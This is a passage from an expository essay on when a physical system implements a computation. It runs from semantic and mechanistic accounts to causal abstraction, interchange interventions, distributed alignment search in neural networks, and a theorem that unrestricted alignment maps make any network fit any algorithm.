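Many philosophers think that a computation must be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". On this semantic account, a physical process is a computation only if it processes representations in an appropriate way, and what the representations stand for helps determine which computation it is. Shagrir, Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have each defended a version of this account. Sprevak suggests that content could also explain what makes two components independent, which appealing to distinct regions failed to do.

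Content can distinguish physically identical machines. A device that adds a 0 to the end of any numeral multiplies by ten among people who count in tens, but by eight among people who count in eights. *Computation in Context* mentions similar cases from Rescorla, in which devices with the same causal structure compute different numerical functions because they belong to different linguistic communities.

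On this account, the rock doesn't compute anything because its states don't stand for anything. The clock's hands stand for the time, but no part of the clock stands for a step in a proof. The calculator's keys and display stand for numbers because people use them that way. It is less clear whether its internal cells stand for anything, since nobody reads them.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three tests for whether an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The carry cell in the calculator passes all three. It holds 1 exactly when the units add up to ten or more, and the circuit for the tens column depends on it. If a stray charge resets it to 0 during 17 + 25, the calculator shows 32, and the cell has misrepresented the sum of the units.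 The device that records its inputs and always outputs 0 passes only the first test. Its record settles whether it has received an even number of 1s, but nothing in the device uses that information. The rock's labels cannot misrepresent anything, because somebody assigned them to fit whatever happened.

The usual objection to the semantic account is that representation is no better understood than computation. Representation is also a poor starting point for a computational theory of mind if content depends on what people believe and intend, because the theory would then explain minds in terms of other mental states. This matters less for a calculator, because a theory of calculators can take their users' intentions for granted. In *Implementation and Interpretation*, Williams (2023) proposes that the semantic account and its rivals answer different questions. One is whether a physical system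 has the structure of a computation, and the other is what the system computes. The device that adds a 0 fits this division well, because it does the same thing to the same marks in both communities and only the meaning of the marks differs.

### Mechanisms with a purpose

Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation tries to do without representation. According to Maley (2023, *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*), it treats a physical computing system as a mechanism, a set of organised parts whose activities together produce some phenomenon. One of the system's purposes must be to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is a variable or one of its values, such as a voltage, and a rule is any map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The processing must also be medium-independent, which means that it responds only to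 certain differences between vehicles and could in principle take place in another material.

Requiring a system to have a purpose before it counts as computing excludes many systems. The heart's beating has the purpose of pumping blood, but the mechanism that makes some eyes green has no purpose. A rock has no purpose, and neither does a naturally occurring clock inside it, so neither computes. A wristwatch has the purpose of keeping time, which might make it a counter but not a prover of theorems. A calculator clearly qualifies, since its purpose is to calculate and its circuits respond only to the difference between two voltage levels.

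Requiring a system to follow a rule excludes far fewer systems. Maley notes that a lawn sprinkler follows a rule in Piccinini's sense, because water pressure and nozzle position determine how the water comes out. Piccinini's account therefore depends heavily on medium independence. Maley argues that under one reading of this condition too many things compute, and under the other nobody can show that a brain computes without assuming that it does. A rule such as "change a 1 to a 0" applies to a physical mechanism only through a translation, for example "change a voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 to one between −0.5 and 0.5". A calculator's designers chose its translation, but a brain had no designers, so somebody has to supply the translation afterwards, which brings back the original problem of choosing a mapping.

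### Labels relative to an aim

*Computation in Context* accepts that we choose the labels and builds that choice into its definition of implementation. A system P implements a computation M *relative to a labelling scheme L* if and only if P and M have the same structure under L. The paper compares this relativity to counting. The nineteenth-century logician Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until somebody decides what to count, since the same pile is fifty-two cards and one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because a question about cards rules out the answer "one".

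By this definition, the rock implements every automaton, but it needs different labels for each. Once somebody fixes the labels, the question of which computation the rock implements is no longer trivial, though there is no good reason to describe a rock in any of these ways. The same is true of the clock and dial. For the calculator, there are good reasons to prefer one labeling scheme, because engineers designed its circuits to keep two voltage levels apart.

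Fixing the labels in advance restores explanations that the triviality argument seemed to rule out. A laptop may take time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it uses selection sort rather than merge sort, which would take time proportional to n log n. That explanation fails if the laptop also implements merge sort in the same sense, but with labels fixed in advance, it doesn't. Some labeling scheme can always make any single prediction come out true, but the calculator's labels, unlike the rock's, keep predicting correctly in new situations. However, the paper doubts that any informative general account can tell us which scheme to prefer, so the choice depends mostly on the standards of each science.

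### One circuit, two gates

Even strict conditions can leave more than one computation standing. *Computation in Context* describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
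| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate. Both labellings use the same wires, the same natural groups of voltages and equally short decoders, and the circuit's purpose may be the same under both. Even what the voltages represent does not always determine which labelling is correct. Suppose the circuit controls a safe with two locks, and 5 volts means "key turned" at the inputs and "open" at the output. The safe opens if both keys are turned, which is AND. It stays shut if at least one key is not turned, which is OR. The ambiguity is harmless here because both descriptions state the same fact.

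Shagrir's device is a more serious case because it can also output a middle voltage, which the AND labelling groups with the low voltages and the OR labelling groups with the high ones. The robust mapping account appears to exclude both labellings and allow only a description with three values, because a middle voltage gives more information about the inputs than either label does.

One could also decide which computation a device implements by looking at what its output affects. If the output feeds a switch that responds only above 5 volts, the device works as an AND gate. But an engineer can connect a second switch that responds above 2.5 volts, and then both computations have effects in the same machine. Shagrir argues that if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, a system that ran two complex automata at once might have two minds. Chalmers accepts this and proposes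 ascribing a mind to a system together with an automaton, rather than to the system alone.

### Structure that survives relabelling

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) tries to define computational structure without an observer's labels. The paper addresses theories of consciousness, but its two criteria concern physical systems in general. First, a property must stay the same when the system's variables are renamed without changing how they behave. Second, the property must rest on a set of variables that constrain one another, and interventions on those variables must reveal this organisation.

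By the first criterion, the pattern that both columns share is a property of the circuit in the table, but being an AND gate rather than an OR gate is not. The rock fails the second criterion because its mapping describes only one path through its possible states. The clock and dial fail too, since neither affects the other. The calculator responds correctly to interventions, as the carry cell shows. But the carry affects the tens and not the reverse, so whether the calculator passes depends on how strictly one reads "constrain one another".

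Ma and Kanai distinguish three kinds of choice, and do not claim to remove the observer entirely. Names such as "0" and "1" are arbitrary. The system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions are theoretical choices, but experiments can show them to be wrong, for instance if an intervention lacks the predicted effect. Once these are chosen, the system's own behaviour is supposed to determine the right level of detail. One measure for this is effective information, which is highest at the level where interventions on the present state are most informative about what follows. For Shagrir's device, researchers would use experiments and measurements to decide whether to divide the voltages into two ranges or three, but only after choosing which wires and interventions to include.

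Every condition still leaves something to settle by other means:

| Condition | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|
| Separate parts | What makes two parts independent if they can share a region |
| States that belong together | Which physical differences are too small to matter |
| Simple translations | How complicated a mapping can be before it stops counting, and how much work the decoder may do |
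| Content | What gives a state its content when nobody designed it or reads it |
| Mechanism and purpose | Which physical ranges count as vehicles in a system without a designer |
| Relativity to an aim | Which labels to use when two schemes serve the aim equally well |
| Structure that survives relabelling | Which measure of the right level of detail to trust when the measures disagree |

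## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard say, roughly, that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal values has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers can make these changes in a real network, so they can test a claim of implementation directly.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality has seven variables. Four of them, x₁ to x₄, hold the objects. The other three have these mechanisms:

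- B₁ ("first pair same?") is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ ("second pair same?") is 1 if x₃ = x₄ and 0 otherwise.
- C (the answer) is 1, or True, if B₁ = B₂ and 0, or False, otherwise.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is False. If we set B₂ to 1, it no longer depends on x₃ and x₄, and the answer becomes True even though the second pair still differs.

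A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations, and their mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that compute them. Whether the network implements the algorithm therefore depends on how the two causal models are related. For a brain or a rock, someone would first have to describe the system as a causal model, and the definition would apply to that description.

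### Two routes to the same result

Let N be the network and A the algorithm, and let Run(N, i) be the values of all the network's variables after an intervention i. To compare the two models we need a function τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω, which does the same for interventions. A is an exact transformation of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

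τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm. Both procedures have to give the same values for all the algorithm's variables.

This equation does not require the algorithm's variables to have separate locations in the network. Constructive abstraction adds that requirement. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, Π_X, and its own function, π_X, that reads the value of X from that group alone:

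X = π_X(values of the variables in Π_X)

The groups cannot overlap, but some network variables may belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the translations built from these groups satisfy the equation for exact transformation.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such grouping amounts to three operations: dropping the variables that have no counterpart in the algorithm, merging each remaining group into a single variable, and then merging values whose differences the algorithm ignores.

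### A network small enough to check by hand

The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for hierarchical equality takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair, and their sum is the size of the difference between the two inputs. Call these sums d₁ = |x₁ − x₂| and d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|. The four units of the second hidden layer then hold ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

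y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

The network's answer is True if y is 0 and False if y is positive. There are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | True |

(The text of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* prints the last two output weights as +0.99. With those weights y would be 1.98 for two unequal pairs, and the answer would be wrong. The matching formula in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.)

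The alignment assigns B₁ to the first two units of the first hidden layer, B₂ to the other two, and C to the output. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer.

An interchange intervention tests this alignment. It runs the network on a base input, but replaces part of the hidden state with what a different input, the source, produces there. Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and copy the two units for B₁:

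| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: False |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: False |
| Base with B₁ from source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | True | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0: True |

Both ordinary runs end in False, but the combination ends in True, as the algorithm predicts. The result is also evidence against the hypothesis that the two units hold a copy of the first object. If they did, the swap would have changed nothing, because both inputs begin with 1, and the answer would have stayed False. The result does not rule out the algorithm that computes only the left relation, which also predicts True. That algorithm is a coarser description of the same network, obtained by dropping B₂. Testing whether the network also computes B₂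 requires swapping the other two units.

One can check every possible swap in this example. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two units for a pair can hold only (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the later layers use only their sum. The four cases in the first table therefore cover everything a swap can produce, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check a larger version with three shapes as objects. Its 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations when B₁ and B₂ come from two different sources.

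Interchange interventions use only values that the network produces on some input. This restriction matters even in the small network. Suppose we set both units for the first pair to 1, which no input does, while the two items in the second pair are the same. We read B₁ as "same" when its units are equal, so the algorithm outputs True. But d₁ is now 2, y is 0.02 and the network outputs False. The definition avoids this conflict by leaving π_X undefined for values that never occur. As a result, the claim that the network implements the algorithm covers only states that the network can reach or that combine parts of such states.

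The restriction also determines how to read the intermediate values. The label for the units' contents on a given input is the value that the algorithm gives B₁ on that input. If two inputs produce the same contents but need different labels, the alignment fails at once. The thousand-row mapping for a random network used the same kind of labelling, but here the labels must also predict the output when someone combines parts of different runs, which labelling alone does not guarantee.

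### Alignment maps

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and the answer is True if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. The network is always right. The obvious alignment assigns p to h₁ and q to h₂. To test it, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy h₁. The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts True. The network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which gives −0.26, so it answers False.

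The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second is x₂. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is then 0.08, and the network's answer is True. The first test failed because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q, so copying one neuron changes part of both.

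An alignment map generalises this trick. It is an invertible function φ that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates without losing anything. If F is the network's original mechanism, the rewritten network has the mechanism

F*(v) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(v)))

This means returning to the old coordinates, computing as before and converting the result to the new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard then define a network N as implementing an algorithm A, relative to a class of permitted alignment maps, if the class contains a map φ such that A is a constructive abstraction of the network obtained by rewriting N with φ. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation.

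The choice of class can decide the answer. The strange algorithm for hierarchical equality stores "first pair same?" and the final answer. An invertible map can turn these two variables into B₁ and B₂, which makes the strange algorithm identical to the natural one. But setting B₁ to 1 then requires fixing the original algorithm's first variable at 1 and making its second variable compute "second pair same?" instead of the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the worry that operations like this may be too unnatural to count. A rotation is a much more modest change.

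### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation to use for a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds one by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input b and a source input s, and record the hidden states h_b and h_s at the chosen layer.
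2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which starts out arbitrary.
3. In the rotated base state, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable X with those from the rotated source state.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish its run.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm by running it on b with X set to the value it has on s.
6. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

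Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula. Let P_X be the operation that keeps the coordinates assigned to X and sets the rest to zero, and let P₀ be the operation that keeps the rest. The new hidden state is

h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P_XRh_s)

The search minimises the cross-entropy between the two outputs, summed over many pairs of base and source. Cross-entropy is a standard penalty that is large when the network gives the desired answer a low probability. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search can change only the coordinates in which researchers describe the hidden state. If the algorithm has two variables, each can have its own source.

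The score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set D of pairs of base and source,

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which the two outputs match after the swap) ÷ (number of pairs in D)

If the source is always identical to the base, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy on the task.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to their trained hierarchical-equality networks, which had 16 or 32 neurons in each layer, and tried three algorithms. The ranges below cover different sizes of network and different numbers of assigned coordinates:

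| Intermediate values in the algorithm | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Left relation only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

These scores are the best of three runs each, measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. The contrast in the first layer is still stark, because all three algorithms solve the task perfectly and the same search was used to fit each one. By the third layer neither relation can be swapped separately, presumably because the network has already combined them.

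Matching without a rotation did much worse. For both relations in the first layer, a brute-force search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. As in the 20-degree example, the same neurons contribute to both relations, so dividing the neurons into groups cannot separate the relations.

A high IIA for a relation does not show that the network has already computed the relation. If a hidden state stores both objects of a pair, copying both also copies whether they are the same. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for the left relation to test whether they encoded the identity of the first object. Its IIA was at most 0.51, so those coordinates seem to store the relation rather than the objects.

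The same check had the opposite result for a version of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match, with an IIA of 1.00, for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But the coordinates for entailment could be split into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. At that point the network was apparently still storing the words and had not yet computed how they were related, which the first IIA alone could not show.

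### Mirrored causal structure

Chalmers proposed that a system implements a computation when its parts mirror the computation's causal structure. Causal abstraction specifies what this mirroring requires. The parts of a combinatorial-state automaton's state become variables, its rules become mechanisms, and the requirement that the system behave correctly in other circumstances becomes a list of interventions with predicted results.

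The new account also usefully relaxes Chalmers's demand for distinct physical regions. Rotated coordinates share neurons, much as the radio signals in Sprevak's objection share the same space. The coordinates are separate because one can set either without disturbing the other, and the order in which one sets them makes no difference. One can therefore test their independence by intervening. But the account now relies on permitted alignment maps where Chalmers relied on physical regions, so somebody has to specify which maps are permitted.

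Constructive abstraction compares the results of running whole models. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stronger "mechanism-level" version, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match its own arrangement of mechanisms in the low-level system. This is perhaps closer to what people ordinarily mean by carrying out an algorithm's steps. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples would satisfy it, and they report that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

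### What an accuracy of 90% means

Exact matches are rare outside small networks, so researchers usually work with approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it by three choices: how to measure the distance between the two results, which interventions to include and how often to use each, and how to summarise the distances in one number. IIA scores each output as right or wrong and averages the scores.

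An IIA of 90% is weaker evidence than it seems if many of the swaps should leave the output unchanged. In hierarchical equality with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, base and source have the same value of B₁ half the time, and the algorithm then predicts the same answer as without the swap. Swapping coordinates that have no effect at all would therefore score 50%. If the network gets every case with equal B₁ values right, an overall score of 90% means that it gets 80% of the remaining cases right.

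The score also depends on how researchers choose the interventions. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that swapping each coordinate with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5, which disrupts the network much more. The score is also subject to sampling error. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, researchers need at least ln(40)/(2ε²) randomly drawn interventions to be 95% confident that a score is within ε of the true average. That is about 2,050 interventions for a margin of three percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of one. The bound assumes that researchers fix the number in advance. If they keep checking the score and stop when it looks good, they need a different and usually wider interval.

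Even a precise average doesn't show where the failures are. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis that succeeds on 70% of interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. Both are possible, and an experiment by Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, shows how the second can happen. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to compute the truth value of (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three parts is true half the time. Using DAS, they found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

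Li and colleagues then drew a graph of the inputs and connected two of them if swapping in either direction gave the predicted output. In one large, densely connected group, "o₁ and o₂" was nearly always false. When it is false, the answer equals o₃, so a location that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the answer. A calculation supports their diagnosis. If the location held exactly o₃ and the three parts were independent, the swap would give the predicted output with probability ¾ × ⅞ + ¼ × ⅝, or about 0.81, which is close to the 78% they found. The first term covers bases in which "o₁ and o₂" is false, and the second covers the rest. So the location held something that often coincides with the answer, and the 78% score does not mean that it held the answer itself 78% of the time.

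Li and colleagues repeated the procedure and found a better algorithm, in which the network first computes "o₁ and o₂" and then combines the result with o₃. In a second task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, had to recall an item from a list of ten groups. The hypothesis that it finds the item by the group's position held for the first three groups and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between.

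Their third case is harder to interpret. They looked for a representation of a city's language in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. IIA was around 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so success within a group is weak evidence that the coordinates encode language.

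When an algorithm matches a network only partly, Pîslar and colleagues assign different algorithms to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 it could swap only the total. In the layers between, several partial sums each had a middling IIA, which suggests that the network is further along in the addition on some inputs than on others. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms matched the network perfectly on half the inputs or fewer, while combinations of two reached 75% and in one case 88%.

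There is a trade-off, because an algorithm that stores only the final sum matches perfectly at every layer but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm with real intermediate steps. But they assign inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed, so some of the improvement may come from selection. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the list task, a classifier that used features of the network's internal state selected inputs with an IIA of 98%.

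IIA compares only outputs, so a explanation could score perfectly even if one of its intermediate variables responded wrongly to an intervention, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, added deliberately broken versions, and tried more than thirty measures on them. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when the tests also intervened on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Applied literally, this requirement would count against the small ReLU network, because changing its second hidden layer changes the answer even though no variable corresponds to that layer. The test therefore needs some allowance for parts that only pass results along.

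An IIA of 90% thus suggests that the network's output will probably match the algorithm's on about nine in ten new swaps drawn in the same way. It does not show that the network runs the algorithm on 90% of inputs or carries out 90% of the algorithm's steps.

### A network with a rare error

Suppose a network matches the simple algorithm except on one input. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that one can always write a variant of the algorithm with the same error built in. By their definition, the network implements the variant and, strictly speaking, not the simple algorithm.

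They give several reasons why the simple algorithm may still explain more. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simple algorithm describes the behavior that the network is being corrected towards. Simpler algorithms may also predict better in general. And we can say that the network *misrepresented* two different objects as the same only if we compare it with the simple algorithm. The variant treats the odd response as correct, which makes misrepresentation impossible, so the state would fail one of Harding's tests for representation.

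The hand-built network shows that these reasons do not always favour the simple algorithm. Its formula for y is positive exactly when one of the differences d₁ and d₂ is more than 199 times the other. If the inputs can be whole numbers from 0 to 200 instead of just 0 and 1, one pair can differ by 200 and the other by 1. The network then answers False, although both pairs are unequal and the right answer is True. This happens for 1,600 of about 1.6 billion possible inputs, or roughly one in a million. Interchange interventions fail equally rarely, so a test with a few thousand swaps would almost certainly give an IIA of 100%. A measure based on the worst case, which some researchers prefer to an average, would count the match as a failure, but only if someone found one of these inputs.

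At least two variants fit this network perfectly. One compares the two judgements of sameness and has a list of 1,600 exceptions. The other computes the size of each difference and returns False if one is more than 199 times the other. Their predictions differ on some inputs up to 1,000. If one pair differs by 1,000 and the other by 5, the simple algorithm and the variant with exceptions both predict True, while the variant that compares sizes predicts False. The network outputs 0.05, which means False. The variant that compares sizes is the better explanation here because the error it reproduces follows from how the network works. A list of exceptions that fits only the known failures is no better a guide to new inputs than the simple algorithm.

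## Unrestricted alignment maps: the theorem that any network fits any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation does not specify which alignment maps to permit. Sutter and colleagues proved that if every invertible map is permitted, any network that solves a task and meets four other conditions implements every algorithm for that task that fits inside the network. This is surprising because interchange interventions seemed to rule out arbitrary labelling.

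### Five assumptions

The theorem covers swaps whose new values come from runs on real inputs, or from runs that already contain such swaps. If the five assumptions below hold, each layer has an invertible map under which all these swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, though the list may never end. Texts of finite length meet this condition, and so do images of a fixed size.
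2. The network loses no information about its input. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the network gives that answer without a tie. It need not be a state that any input produces.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own coordinate, the order of the layers respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
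5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

### A roundabout algorithm for XOR

XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Take a network with two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, that outputs 1 if the units differ by more than ½ and 0 otherwise. It seems to compare its inputs. The following algorithm gets the same answers in a more roundabout way:

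- Set v = x₁ AND x₂.
- If v = 1, output 0. Otherwise, output x₁ OR x₂.

A suitable map makes the algorithm fit even though no part of the network computes AND. The map rewrites the hidden state in two new coordinates. The first is v, and the second is a serial number for the input (10 for 00, 20 for 01, 30 for 10 and 40 for 11).

| Run | New coordinates | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
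| Input 00 | (0, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Input 01 | (0, 20) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 10 | (0, 30) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Input 11 | (1, 40) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 00 with v = 1 | (1, 10) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 01 with v = 1 | (1, 20) | (6, 6) | 0 |
| 10 with v = 1 | (1, 30) | (7, 7) | 0 |
| 11 with v = 0 | (0, 40) | (5, 0) | 1 |

Suppose the base is 01 and v comes from the source 11. The algorithm then has v = 1, so it outputs 0. In the network, the swap produces the coordinates (1, 20). No input produces this combination, because v is 0 on the input 01, so we are free to choose the hidden state it stands for. We choose (6, 6), from which the network outputs 0. We assign hidden states to the other three swaps in the same way, then pair off the remaining points of the plane one to one, which makes the map invertible. Every swap now gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The same method would work for any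 other algorithm for XOR with one intermediate value.

The first four rows depend on the assumption that the network solves the task. On an ordinary run, the map converts the hidden state into new coordinates and straight back, so it cannot correct a wrong answer.

The labels depend on the network losing no information about the input. If the hidden layer held only x₁ + x₂, the inputs 01 and 10 would share a hidden state. An algorithm whose intermediate value was x₁ would need to label that state both 0 and 1.

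For the last four rows, we need hidden states that lead to the right outputs. The third assumption guarantees at least one for each output. Networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change to that state leaves the answer the same, which means there are infinitely many suitable states.

The spare coordinate preserves information about the base input. If v took up the whole hidden state, copying v from a run on 10 into a run on 00 would erase all information about 00, and the network would output 1 where the algorithm predicts 0.

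Countability matters when there are infinitely many inputs, though not when there are four, because the map must never run out of labels or unused hidden states.

### The proof, layer by layer

The general proof works from the input towards the output. If none of the algorithm's variables belongs to a layer, the map leaves that layer's hidden state unchanged. If some do, Sutter and colleagues build the map in two stages.

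The proof starts with the hidden states that can occur before any intervention at that layer, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. There are only countably many of these states. The map gives each one new coordinates so that no two states share a value in *any* coordinate, which is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole hidden state, which determines the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. The spare coordinate also holds this information, and it is never swapped, so the information survives an intervention.

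The second stage handles the combinations of coordinates that swaps at this layer create. These coordinates determine the current value of each variable, and therefore the algorithm's answer. The map sends each combination back to an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer. Such a state is always available, because each answer has uncountably many suitable states and the construction uses only countably many. A final step extends the map to every other vector.

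If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof needs more than the second assumption as stated above. Swaps create states that no input produces, and later layers must keep these states distinct too. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the requirement as a roughly one-to-one relation between layers, which would cover these states. The extra condition is unnecessary when all the variables are in one layer.

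The proof doesn't guarantee that the map is continuous or easy to learn. For a finite number of inputs, as in the XOR example, a smooth map is enough, but it may have to distort the space in very complicated ways.

### Real networks and the assumptions

Many components of a neural network can send different inputs to the same output, so it was long unclear whether networks lose information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses none. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended this to trained models. The proof uses the distance between the hidden states for two prompts, as a function of the network's weights. For transformers this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with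 no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different hidden states, so random weights do too with probability one. Gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also found no two prompts that shared a hidden state in billions of comparisons on six language models. They wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the hidden states at one layer. So a language model has what Chalmers called an input memory.

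The guarantee assumes exact real numbers. On a computer, a hidden state of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can take about 10⁴⁹³² values. There are about 10⁹⁶²³ possible texts of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so some must share a hidden state at the last token. The tests suggest this makes no difference for texts anyone is likely to use.

Reachability is also plausible for transformers. Many of them normalise a vector before each block of computation and then add the block's output to the original vector. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that any continuous block used in this way can produce every possible vector, because normalisation limits the size of what the block adds and a suitable starting vector can always make up the difference. The exception is the final step from hidden state to word, where a model with a large vocabulary and a small hidden state may be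 unable to rank some words first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

### Maps learned for small networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with each of three kinds of map. The weakest only selects neurons, the next is linear and amounts to a rotation, and the strongest is a reversible network, in which each step can be undone exactly.

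On hierarchical equality, linear maps again gave much lower IIA for the two relations by the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the evidence that the relations are easier to swap in early layers depended on using rotations.

In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer for the algorithm that uses both relations, in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the networks were trained.

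A further experiment is more telling, because the researchers themselves had built in the algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the second pair matches and so does at least one of the others. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "first and second pairs match" and "second and third pairs match" and returns True if either holds. The other, And-Or, computes "second pair matches" and "first or third pair matches" and returns True if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that specific neurons in the second layer played the roles of And-Or-And's variables, and others in the same way for And-Or. They then tested both algorithms on both kinds of network:

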